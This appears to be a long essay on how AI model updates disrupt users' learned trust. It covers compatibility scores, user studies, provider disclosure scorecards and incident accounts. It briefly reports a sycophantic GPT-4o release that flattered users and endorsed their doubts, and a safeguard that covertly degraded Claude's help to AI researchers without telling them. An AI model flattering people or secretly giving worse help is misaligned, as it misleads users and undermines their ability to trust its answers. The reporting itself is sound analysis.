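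A workshop paper by the same team, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes the set-up. Each worker judged 150 objects. Marvin's accuracy was 80% at first, and its errors followed a rule such as "blue and square". At the 75th object, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors. For example, Marvin might be wrong only about small blue squares after the update. For others, it also introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right.

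Workers whose update only removed errors did better than workers who had no update, while those whose update introduced new errors did worse, even though their Marvin was more accurate. The latter group's results fell right after the change, then settled as they learned the new rule.

The payoffs help to explain why relearning was so expensive. A worker who knows the old rule perfectly accepts Marvin's advice on 80% of objects and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose that after the update Marvin errs on 15% of objects, all of them ones she has learned to accept. If she keeps following the old rule, she accepts right advice on 65% of objects and wrong advice on 15%, and her average falls to 0.2 cents. Once she has learned the new rule, she earns 3.4 cents. To earn more over the remaining 75 objects than she would have without the update, she would have to learn the new rule from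 the first four, which would probably include no more than one error.

### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues use a compatibility score to measure how far an update preserves what users have learned. The score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

Suppose the old version of Ruth's assistant gets 950 of 1,000 questions right. Ruth has learned exactly which 50 it gets wrong and answers those correctly herself, so she makes no errors. The new version gets 980 right, but all 20 of its errors are on questions the old version got right. It still gets 930 of the original 950 right, so its compatibility score is about 98%. Ruth still answers the same 50 questions herself and accepts the rest, so her errors rise from 0 to 20, even though the assistant's errors have fallen from 50 to 20.

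The table compares this with two other ways the same 20 errors could fall. It also includes Owen, who accepts every answer.

| Version | Compatibility score | Ruth's errors | Owen's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 50 errors | – | 0 | 50 |
| New version, all 20 errors among the old 50 | 100% | 0 | 20 |
| New version, 20 errors scattered at random | 98.0% | 19 | 20 |
| New version, all 20 errors where the old version was right | 97.9% | 20 | 20 |

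A score of 98% is barely above 97.9%, the lowest this update could get, because a version with only 20 errors can get at most 20 of the old version's right answers wrong. The score therefore means little without the new version's accuracy. When the score equals that accuracy, as it does when the errors fall at random, knowing where the old version failed does not help predict where the new one will.

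Owen gains from all three updates. An incompatible update harms only people who have learned something about the old version, and the more they have learned, the more they can lose. In the worst case, Ruth makes as many errors as Owen and also spends time on 50 questions that the assistant would now get right.

The harm also depends on which answers a person trusts. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible if it adds no errors to the cases that a particular user rightly trusted before. If Ruth checks every filing date, new errors on dates do her little harm, but they could harm a colleague who has learned to trust the AI's dates. A provider with many users can't easily track what each one trusts, so the score counts every case.

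### Training a model not to make new errors

Ordinary retraining does not seem to preserve what users have learned about a model. Bansal and colleagues trained simple prediction models on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and compared the two versions. The table shows their results for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. AUC measures how well the model separates the two outcomes it predicts.

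| Prediction | AUC, old version | AUC, new version | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a convict will reoffend | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Whether a borrower will default | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Whether a patient will die in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |

Small neural networks scored between 53% and 76%. Every new version was better overall, but it got many cases wrong that the old one had got right. The scores are a poor guide to how much a modern language model changes between versions, because these models were small and going from 200 to 5,000 examples is a drastic update.

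The team also proposed a remedy. Developers train a model by minimising its loss, a number that grows when the model gives a low probability to the right answer. The usual loss takes no account of what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for new errors, which they call dissonance:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on the cases the old version got right

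This amounts to counting each of those cases 1 + λ times. If λ is 1, a new error counts twice as much in training as an old error that the model fails to fix. The developer chooses λ, and a higher value makes the new model more compatible but less accurate. In the team's tests, the first increases in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little, and later ones reduced it more. The team also tried rewarding the new model for imitating the old one, but a model trained that way may also copy the old one's mistakes.

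Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), an account of the work for general readers, suggests that when compatibility would reduce accuracy too much, developers should find ways to explain to users how the model has changed. Even measuring compatibility would be harder for a general-purpose assistant than in these tests. The provider would have to decide which questions to include and what counts as a right answer, and a high compatibility score on those questions might not hold for the ones Ruth asks.

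### Noticing a change that nobody announces

Marvin's workers saw the result of every choice, so they could soon tell that their old rule had stopped working. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested people without that feedback. The 252 participants used search results from a face recognition model to look for other photographs of people in American Civil War portraits. Each of the eight trials used one of two Microsoft models, released in 2017 and 2021, chosen at random. After every trial except the first, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous trial, which gave 1,764 comparisons.

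Participants reported a change 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it had not. Overall, they were right in 49% of comparisons, which is about chance. The two reporting rates together show only that participants tended to answer "different", although the paper describes them as better at noticing a change than at noticing that nothing had changed.

The number of possible matches on the screen was a good cue to which model was running, since the old model returned an average of 378 per search and the new one returned 20. Participants saw both numbers when they compared two trials, but the difference had no clear effect on their answers. Speed had no clear effect either, although for some participants the researchers made one of the models take 12 seconds instead of three to five. The number of results varied from portrait to portrait, and nobody told participants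 whether they had guessed correctly, so they had little chance to learn which cue to use. They relied instead on how accurate the model had seemed in each trial. This can mislead, because some portraits had no match in the database, and even a good model can look bad on those.

Participants still rated the new model as more accurate, at 34 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 18 for the old one. They were responding to better results without knowing that the model had changed, so a user's trust can move in the right direction even if she misses the update. But these ratings are averages over about 1,000 searches with each model. A single participant did only about four searches with each, too few for a dependable comparison.

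The new model made participants somewhat better at the task. They found 63% of the true matches among the search results with the new model and 56% with the old one. When they declared a match, they were right about 81% of the time with either model. Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement minimal, but the 63% and 56% exclude true matches that the model never retrieved. In the researchers' tests, the new model retrieved 76% of true matches and the old one 54%. If we can simply multiply the retrieval rate by the rate at which participants found retrieved matches, they found roughly 48% of all true matches with the new model and 30% with the old one.

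People can therefore benefit from an unannounced improvement without adapting to it, as long as the new version does not start failing where they have learned to trust the AI. The participants did work slightly faster with the new model, spending 17 seconds less on each search. Believing that the model had changed made almost no difference on its own to how they worked.

### What people read into an announcement

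Announcing an update lets users know when to give their old experience less weight. It may also lead them to expect an improvement, whether or not there has been one.

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, asked 300 people to judge whether a simulated AI had correctly named shapes or animals. Half of the pictures were easy, such as a circle or a cat. The rest were invented shapes or obscure animals, which participants could only guess at. Participants got no feedback, but they could see the AI's mistakes on easy pictures, such as calling a rectangle a triangle. The AI named 80% of the first ten pictures correctly, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten.

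Before the last ten, four-fifths of the participants read a message from the AI. Depending on the group, the AI apologised, promised to do better, denied that it was to blame, or said that its model had been updated. The others read no message.

The update message restored the most trust. People who read it ended with trust about 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who read no message, and higher than trust had been in the first phase. An apology helped less, a promise was no better than no message, and trust was lowest after a denial. The AI was equally accurate in every group. One participant explained, "I assumed the updated model would produce more accurate judgements."

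Part of this rise in trust was reasonable. If the model really was new, the ten bad answers came from the old one, and people had good reason to discount them. That would explain why trust returned to roughly its starting level, but not why it rose higher, since the AI was no more accurate than it had been at the start.

When the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, average trust dropped by only about 0.7 points, and a few sentences about an update restored roughly that much. The AI did improve after the message. No group was told about an update and then given an AI that was still bad, so it is unclear from this study how long the extra trust would have lasted if the bad answers had continued. Pareek and colleagues also compared the messages by questionnaire, so it is unclear whether people who felt more trust accepted more of the AI's answers.

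In an experiment on explanations, Wang and Yin (2023, *Watch Out for Updates*) had people make 15 predictions with an AI's help, told them that the AI was being updated, and then had them make 15 more. After the update, everyone saw the same AI predictions for the same cases, but different groups saw different explanations for them. Each explanation gave the two facts that had counted most in the AI's prediction. Participants never learned whether a prediction was right.

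In two experiments, with 394 and 412 people, an AI predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan and explained its predictions. In one, the explanations at first used factors that seemed irrelevant, such as the month in which the loan was issued. For some participants, an update replaced these with sensible factors, such as income and credit score, and their stated trust rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation more than that of participants whose explanations stayed the same. In the other experiment, the update replaced sensible factors with irrelevant ones, and stated trust fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Both results could just about be due to chance, but the effects were larger and clearer, at about half a standard deviation, among people who had correctly learned how the AI explained itself before the update.

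The changed explanations had no reliable effect on how often people followed the AI's predictions, although the update would have seemed to matter if researchers had only surveyed people's trust. The AI in these experiments was a simple statistical model, and its explanations were much shorter than a chatbot's.

In a third experiment, 361 people judged which mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most of them knew little about. The new explanations made no reliable difference to trust. But among people who had understood the AI's earlier explanations, those who saw a bigger change in the explanations tended to think the new model was more accurate. The same was true in the loan experiments. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect updates to be improvements and take a big change as a sign of a big improvement.

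This creates a risk for Ruth if a new version justifies its answers differently. If the new reasons sound like an accountant's, she may trust the assistant more even though its answers are no better, much as people without feedback trusted a model that agreed with them. If the reasons are correct but unfamiliar, she may trust it less.

### Telling a good update from a bad one

A user who knows about an update still has to judge whether it helped. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested ways of showing people what an update had changed. Each of the 280 participants trained a simulated agent that moved around a small board, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, the participant watched the agent and corrected its moves. The system then offered an updated agent that fitted those corrections, and in most groups the participant could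 accept or reject it.

The participants knew that an update could make the agent worse, and many updates did not help. In the group that received every update automatically, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the board where the participant had corrected it, but only 65% improved its average score over 18 boards.

The other groups first watched the old and new agents side by side, some on the board they already knew, some on a random board, and some on the board where the agents' scores differed most. The table compares the groups that saw the familiar board with those that saw the board with the biggest score difference.

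| What participants had to judge | Right after seeing the familiar board | Right after seeing the board with the biggest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates, judged over all 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Helpful updates, judged on the familiar board only | 89.8% | 77.7% |

People who saw the familiar board accepted most of the harmful updates, despite the warning. They may have assumed that their own corrections had helped. But even a careful observer could have misjudged some updates, because they improved the agent on the familiar board and made it worse elsewhere. In the group that received updates automatically, at least 9% of the updates must have had this effect (the gap between 74% and 65%).

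At the end, participants chose whether they or their agent would play for a cash bonus. Among participants who had seen the biggest differences between versions, those who let their agent play had better agents than those who played themselves. The other groups did not show this pattern. Seeing the biggest differences seems to have helped people learn when to rely on the new version, as well as whether to accept it.

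Yet participants rated the familiar board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent, and overall satisfaction was about the same in each group. A provider who chose a display by asking users which they liked would probably not choose the one that protected them better.

Ruth lacks the information needed to find the most revealing case. Solomon and colleagues had both versions of the agent and an exact formula for scoring them, so they could search for the board where the scores differed most. A provider might do something similar with a set of tax questions whose answers are known. If Ruth just repeats a question that the old version answered well and gets another good answer, she learns little about the questions she hasn't repeated.

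### Missing an improvement and missing a decline

After an update, a user who misses new errors loses far more than one who doesn't notice that old errors are gone. In the assembly-line task, a worker who doesn't notice that Marvin has stopped making some of its old errors earns 3.2 cents an object instead of 3.4. A worker who doesn't notice that the errors have moved to objects she accepts earns 0.2 cents instead of 3.4, a loss 16 times as large. The 16-cent penalty accounts for much of this difference, but the imbalance exists wherever a mistake is much worse than having to check.

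People react when an AI gets worse, but often too slowly to avoid most of the damage. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), participants chose a move on their own, then made a final choice with an AI's advice. The researchers made the advice much worse after the 20th trial.

| Trials | Share of final choices that were good |
|---|---|
| 11–20, good advice | 70% |
| 21–25, bad advice | 21% |
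| 26–30, bad advice | 33% |

Participants' first choices were hardly affected, so their performance fell because of what they did after seeing the advice. By the last five trials, they had recovered about a quarter of the loss. Of 48 people whose results the researchers could analyse individually, only 8.3% got back to at least 90% of their earlier performance. That is a demanding standard, because even someone who sensibly ignored the bad advice would have lost the help that the good advice used to give. People might also have recovered further if they had been given more than only ten trials.

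Trust can also be slow to recover when the AI improves again. In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, people who received no message regained only part of their trust when the AI returned to 80% accuracy. Some of that caution made sense, since they had just seen the AI fail on almost all of ten consecutive pictures and had no explanation for it.

A notice of change could help in both situations, but none of these experiments made the most useful comparison, which would give two groups the same harmful update and announce it to only one. Evidence from Pareek and colleagues suggests that a notice might even do harm at first if users took it as a promise of better answers. Telling users what had become worse might have the opposite effect.

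### From half an hour to months of use

Most of these experiments took less than half an hour. The typical participant spent about 12 minutes with Wang and Yin's AI, 14 minutes with the one that named shapes and animals, and 25 minutes training the agent. People can learn a simple rule in that time, but they hardly have time to form a habit. Ruth has used her assistant for eight months, so she has more to unlearn than the participants did. If the new version lasts, she will also have much longer to get to know it.

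Mohanty and colleagues saw no sign that participants became better at spotting changes over the seven comparisons, though the researchers think longer use might help. Their task also lacked the changes in tone and layout that can alert users to a new chatbot model.

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) used chat records to follow 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and chose to try its successor, GPT-4. Each had more than three sessions with both models. The study compared how varied their wording was before and after the switch, and suggests that a new model may prompt users to start exploring again. If so, users don't simply carry over their old habits. But these people chose to switch, which makes them more likely to experiment than someone whose model changes without notice. Varied wording also doesn't show whether they learned where GPT-4 was reliable.

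A second study by Mohanty and colleagues was closer to Ruth's situation. It followed ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying old portraits. The site had added the 2021 face recognition model and let users switch between it and the 2017 one. Users knew which model was new, but nobody told them how it differed. They kept diaries for two weeks while investigating ten photographs each.

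Seven of the ten users preferred the new model overall. For individual photos, users chose the new model 54 times, the old one 27 times and both 19 times. Some liked the new model's short lists, while others enjoyed looking through hundreds of faces. Using both was reasonable because each model sometimes found a match the other missed. Users lose that option when a provider withdraws the old version.

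Experience with the models did not give users a shared or accurate understanding of what had changed. One user thought the new model was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths, while another thought the old one considered a wider range of features. Two said the old model was slower, although both models took the same time to return results. Another user concluded that the new model could read the writing on the photographs.

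## How deployed AI tools change, and whether users notice

Users of Civil War Photo Sleuth knew which of the tool's two models was new and could go back to the old one. People who use commercial chatbots often have neither advantage. Providers' pages from 2026 show how often the models change and how little users learn about each change.

### How often models change

According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI introduced chat-latest, an alias for a current ChatGPT model, on 28 May 2026. It moved the alias to a new version on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October, after 27, 43 and 62 days. None of these entries explains how the model's answers changed, so a developer who reads them can tell when her experience with the model may have become outdated, but not which parts of it are affected.

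Anthropic has released models at a similar pace. Its *Model deprecations* page lists the earliest date it might retire each current model. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 that is 28 September 2027, exactly a year after the launch date in Anthropic's release notes. If the other models follow the same rule, Anthropic released twelve models between February and November 2026, not counting its Mythos models. The Opus models alone came out on 5 February, 16 April, 28 May, 24 July and 22 September, or about every eight weeks. That is too often for someone who checks two answers a day to detect a modest change in reliability from one Opus model to the next.

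Developers who build on a snapshot can use it for much longer. The table combines dates from Anthropic and OpenAI. The two OpenAI shutdowns have not happened yet.

| Snapshot | Withdrawn from the provider's API | Time since the date in its name | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-opus-4-1-20250805 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 2 months |
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |
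| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |

A developer who checks two answers a day would check 730 in a year, so she could measure a snapshot's reliability quite well before losing access to it. She would then have to start again with the replacement. Running both models on the same questions during the notice period would help, although two months may be short for that. GPT-4o's three months' notice is half of OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models.

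These dates apply only to the providers' own services, and other companies may drop a model sooner or keep it longer. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that its programming assistant, Copilot, would drop Claude Sonnet 4.6 for everyone except individual subscribers on annual plans. Anthropic will keep the model on its API until at least February 2027. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud service planned to offer Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it.

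A provider can also repair a model without renaming it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to developers on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images, and it advised developers who use images to repeat their tests. Anyone who had tried the models on scanned invoices before the fix and ruled them out for that task was now relying on an outdated result. OpenAI announced the fix only in a log that few people outside software development read.

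### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall examined this kind of disclosure systematically in August 2026. Their Silent Updates Scorecard puts 29 questions to the public documents and APIs of nine companies that develop models, with four more for seven hosts, which are companies that run other developers' models for customers. The main results for the nine developers were:

| What the developer does | Developers |
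|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 |
| Keeps public release notes | 8 |
| Explains how to fix software to one snapshot | 5 |
| Documents changes in the behaviour of existing versions | 3 or 4 (the paper gives both figures) |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it tested for safety | 1 |
| Lets an outsider confirm that a served answer came from the tested version | 0 |

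Developers announce new models and prices much more reliably than changes to models people already use. Yet those changes are more likely to surprise users, because a launch comes with a new name and some publicity.

The last row is zero because outsiders can't connect an API reply to a published safety test. The reply includes a model name, but an outsider would also need to know which snapshot the company had tested and confirm that the same snapshot, with the same system prompt and filters, had produced the reply. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but developers call the model by names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't match the two sets of names. Anthropic comes closest because it names the snapshot it tested, but its customers still have to take the company's word that they are getting that snapshot.

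Better disclosure is technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each model by a hash, a code computed from the model's files that changes if the files do. A customer who records the hash can later confirm that she is using an identical model. Another host, Together AI, publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Microsoft's Azure service adds its own content filter to OpenAI's models by default, so the same model may refuse a question there that it would answer elsewhere.

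The scorecard measures disclosure, so a low score doesn't mean that a company changes its models often or in secret. One person scored all the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score them independently. Both relied on public information, so they could not observe system prompts, routing or changes to the weights. Researchers have to test a model at different times to find out whether its behaviour has changed.

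### Changes that outsiders have measured

In the best-known early test, from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks. They reported large changes on several tasks, and many people took the results as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Critics replied that some of the declines reflected the format of the answers. In the programming test, for example, an answer passed only if it ran exactly as the model had returned it. The June version of GPT-4 often put formatting marks around its code, so it failed even when the code was sound. This change would have broken software that ran the answers automatically, but a programmer who copied the code out by hand would not have been affected.

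Chen, Zaharia and Zou also asked the same version the same questions twice. Its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another, according to Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). A researcher comparing two versions has to subtract this variation before treating the remaining difference as a change between versions, and a user who gets a different answer from last week's has to allow for it too.

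*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots respond to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. A second AI model played the user for 20 turns, and graders marked each reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. The API alias gpt-5-chat-latest had been given the same kind of test in August 2025. When the team tested it again in October, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

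A model name that ends in "latest" is meant to point to different versions over time, so the change itself is unsurprising. It is less certain how much of the reversal came from the model, because the August results came from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark, and the October results came from the team's own run through a different service. The study measured how the model treats vulnerable people, not how often it gets facts right, so it doesn't show that reliability changed by a similar amount.

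Kirgis and colleagues also compared the API with the ChatGPT app. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and in the app it referred people to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less, and in the opposite direction. OpenAI provides these API models so that developers can test what ChatGPT users get, but a researcher who detects a change through the API can't assume that Ruth's app has changed in the same way, or at all.

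Liu (2026) claims in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* that even a dated snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, changed. In the experiment, another AI tried different styles of answer, GPT-4o picked the better of two, and the AI moved towards the styles that won. Liu measured how much practice on one kind of task changed the AI's final styles on another, where 0 means no effect. In eight runs in May 2026, the average was 1.18 and no run was below 0.73. In eight runs in June with the same settings, every result was 0. Liu considered a silent update the only plausible explanation.

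That conclusion is too strong. The May and June requests both went through a reseller, which might have switched models or returned faulty replies. When Liu repeated the test through a second service on 27 June, the effect returned. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot, it must have either changed it back within weeks or served different versions through the two resellers. A fault at the first reseller would explain the results at least as well. The process involves random choices, so eight results of exactly zero also look more like a broken connection than a change in the judge's preferences. The case is therefore weak evidence that providers alter their snapshots, though the cause may not matter to users, since anyone who relied on that reseller would have got different results under an unchanged name.

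### A flattering update that users liked at first

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a markedly sycophantic version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes why the company's checks didn't prevent the release. The update did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small number of users had also tried it and seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before its release, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and user data and released the update.

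OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, user reactions and internal data had made the problem clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

People therefore correctly reported the problem within days, and a few experts had sensed it before the release. But ordinary users had also helped to cause it, because the company had trained the new version partly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes can favour agreeable answers. It then took the approval of its test users as a reason to go ahead. Ratings are a poor way to detect a fault that people enjoy. Lu and Yin's experiments make the users' approval less surprising, because they found that people who get no feedback tend to trust a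 model that agrees with them.

### Three faults behind a month of complaints

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's models complained that the answers had become worse. The company eventually found three separate faults. According to InfoQ's (2025) summary of the company's account, one fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. Another corrupted the output of several models for four to nine days, and a third interfered for almost two weeks with how Claude Haiku 3.5 selected its next word.

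The routing fault began on 5 August and at first affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. It spread after a change on 29 August and affected 16% of them in the worst hour, on 31 August. If the model was normally right 95% of the time and got every misrouted request wrong, which is surely too pessimistic, its reliability would have fallen to about 94% at first and 80% at the peak. No individual could have detected the first drop by counting errors. Detecting the second would have taken about 70 checked answers from before the change and 70 from after it, but the peak lasted only an hour.

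Once the system had sent a request to the wrong server, it usually sent the follow-up questions there too. An unlucky user could get a whole conversation of poor answers while most people noticed nothing. This made the faults much easier for affected users to spot than an average would suggest. It also made the complaints confusing, because people with identical subscriptions disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

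Users were right about the decline, and Willison's commentary *Anthropic* quotes the company's admission that its own evaluations had failed to capture it. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked people for detailed reports that helped it find the faults. Even so, the routing fault lasted a month before the company repaired it.

Some of the complaints at the time must have been mistaken. On Google's cloud service, the routing fault affected fewer than one request in 250,000. If a customer there read the complaints online and then thought she saw the same decline in the answers she got, the fault was almost certainly not the cause.

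### Claude Code in spring 2026

Much the same thing happened with Claude Code the following spring, this time because of three changes to the product around the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the tool and which features they relied on. According to Anthropic, the last change, an instruction to keep responses short, lasted four days, and the other two lasted longer.

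On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the program sometimes thought for so long that it seemed to have frozen. A message inside the program told users about the change, but they soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting easier to see, but most people left it on medium, and the company restored the higher default on 7 April. This case is unusual because users were told about the change and could reverse it themselves. A message on the day of a change apparently does little to help someone who sees the effects a week later and doesn't connect the two.

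The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it at every later step. The model no longer had access to its reasons for earlier choices, repeated itself and picked odd tools. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and the company took more than a week to find the cause. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

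Anthropic had started investigating the reports in early March, but at first found them hard to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its staff's use of the tool nor its internal tests reproduced the problems. It eventually credited the users who had sent reports through the program or posted specific, reproducible examples. General remarks that the tool had become stupid seem to have been much less useful.

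Users were right that something had changed, but many of their explanations would have been wrong. The model's weights had stayed the same, and people who used the same models through the API did not have these problems. A programmer who noticed the problems, concluded that Opus 4.6 itself had got worse, and stopped using it everywhere would have misjudged the cause. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the company rejected the accusation that it had not been open about the problems.

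### Safeguards that users could not see

In June 2026 a dispute arose over answers that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. The company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card, a report on the model's safety tests. It disclosed in one paragraph that when the system detected a request about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it would limit the quality of its help without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The system also switched to a weaker model for risky requests about biology and cybersecurity, but it did so openly.

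Researchers and developers objected within hours, and some called it sabotage. Anthropic apologised, accepted that hiding the safeguard was the wrong choice, and promised to make it visible, so that flagged requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice each time. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's reasons for hiding it. People can probe a visible safeguard for ways around it, so it has to be sturdier and takes longer to build. An invisible one can be narrower, so it stops fewer harmless requests by mistake.

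This was not a silent update by Abraham and Bucknall's definition, since the safeguard was there from the first day and the company had described it publicly. But it was arguably worse than a silent update for someone trying to learn how reliable the model is. A researcher who got poor help with her training code would have concluded that the model was bad at such work, and she had no way to discover that it could do better. The critics learned about the safeguard by reading the system card, not by noticing weak answers. If the company had left out that paragraph, the safeguard might have gone unnoticed for a long time, because it affected so few requests and its effects looked like ordinary mistakes.

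### How much a complaint proves

In several of these cases, users correctly reported a problem that the company's tests had missed. But published cases come mostly from times when users were right, because companies write detailed accounts when they find a fault and seldom when they investigate complaints and find nothing. These cases are therefore weak evidence that users are good at noticing changes. In the experiment by Mohanty and colleagues, people raised false alarms about as readily as true ones. Nobody has published a comparable figure for complaints about deployed AI tools.

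Suppose a provider makes a harmful change in one week out of ten, and complaints surge in 90% of those weeks. How strongly a surge indicates a harmful change still depends on the missing figure, which is how often complaints surge in the other weeks.

| Ordinary weeks in which complaints surge | Chance that a surge reflects a harmful change |
|---|---|
| 2% | 83% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 25% |

Users will probably sometimes suspect an update when there hasn't been one. One reason is that an unchanged tool can answer the same question differently. For a small study, *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent GPT-4o mini the same prompts 20 or 30 times each. At a setting that allows moderate randomness, nearly every answer had new wording. Different words can carry the same meaning, so this doesn't show that the model was often wrong, but a user who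 repeats an old question and gets a noticeably different answer may well suspect an update. Another reason is that people who succeed with easy requests move on to harder ones, so the tool fails more often even though it hasn't changed.

Public complaints can also mislead, because people who had a normal day rarely post about it. If a million people each ask ten questions a day of a tool that is right 95% of the time, about 1,000 of them will get at least four wrong answers each day by chance alone. If one in 50 of those people writes about it, 20 posts will appear, each describing a sudden and dramatic decline. Someone who reads only the posts can't tell how many users were satisfied, and all 20 reports could be sincere even though the tool hadn't changed.

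A rise in complaints is more informative than the number of complaints. If the tool's reliability fell to 90%, about 12,800 people would have a day that bad, and the 20 posts would become more than 250. A million users can therefore reveal within a day a decline that Ruth would need months to confirm, but only if people remain equally willing to post. If a popular post about the tool getting worse prompted a quarter of the people who had a day that bad to write, instead of one in 50, the number of posts would also rise to about 250, even though the tool had not changed. News of an update could have the same effect, because people would start looking for differences and blame the new version for errors they used to ignore.

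Users also complain only about faults they can see and dislike. Programmers noticed within weeks that Claude Code had become forgetful, but the users in OpenAI's trial approved of a sycophantic model. If Ruth's assistant began confidently giving last year's payroll threshold, most of the people who received it would have no reason to complain.

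## Whether published reliability figures should replace personal experience

A million users can reveal a decline in a tool's reliability within a day, but only incidentally and only if enough of them complain. Professional testers set out to measure reliability, and if they do it better than Ruth can, she could look up their figure instead of counting errors herself.

### The case for replacement

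A test of 1,000 questions can measure a reliability of 95% to within about 1.4 percentage points. After 20 checks of her own, which take ten days, Ruth's margin would be almost 10 points. Testers also know the right answers in advance, so they never assume an answer was right just because no problem came to light. They score every answer, not just the suspicious ones, and they don't rely on memory, whereas a user may remember one serious mistake and forget fifty good answers.

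They can also quickly produce a new figure for each version. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared GPT-6.2 Astra with its rivals on 17 November, around the time of the model's release. Ruth would have needed months to measure a modest difference from the previous model.

But if she gave up experience altogether and applied a published reliability figure of 95% to every answer, she would be in the same position as her colleague Owen. Her trust might be well calibrated, but she could no longer pick out the answers most likely to be wrong. If someone published separate figures for tax rules and filing dates, she would regain some of that ability.

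### Following the more reliable judge

The philosophical version of this case is computational reliabilism. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, quotes Durán and Formanek's 2018 definition. Roughly, a person has good reason to believe a result if a reliable computer simulation produced it, even if she can't follow how. Supporters have since applied the idea to machine learning. They judge reliability by a system's technical quality, its use of established scientific knowledge, and its fit with the aims of the communities that have to accept its results, so an accuracy figure covers only part of what they mean by reliability.

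The theory seems to imply that when a person and an AI disagree, the person should follow whichever is more reliable. Hatherley objects that researchers have seldom established which is more reliable, and that claims of AI superiority over human experts have usually turned out to be exaggerated or misleading when examined more closely. He was writing in 2025, mainly about medicine, and his objection is weaker now because AI has improved so much since then.

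His other objection applies however good AI is. Reliability can differ between the whole population, a local community and patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one group's figure over the others. A general figure therefore doesn't settle a disagreement about a particular case.

Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time overall and Ruth, working alone, is right 85% of the time on every kind of question. If each question has two possible answers and their errors are unrelated, the assistant is right in 61% of their disagreements, so she should defer to it. But on filing dates, where the assistant is right only 70% of the time, it is right in just 29% of their disagreements. If she deferred to it on filing dates because of the overall figure, she would usually replace a right answer with a wrong one.

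A reliabilist could reply that Ruth should use the figure for dates. That helps, but the tool may be more or less accurate on dates for small building firms than on dates in general, and its accuracy may also differ in a year when the rules changed. Each narrower group fits her question better but contains fewer tested cases. A test of 1,000 questions might include 200 about dates and only five about dates for firms like hers.

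### Disagreements between two versions

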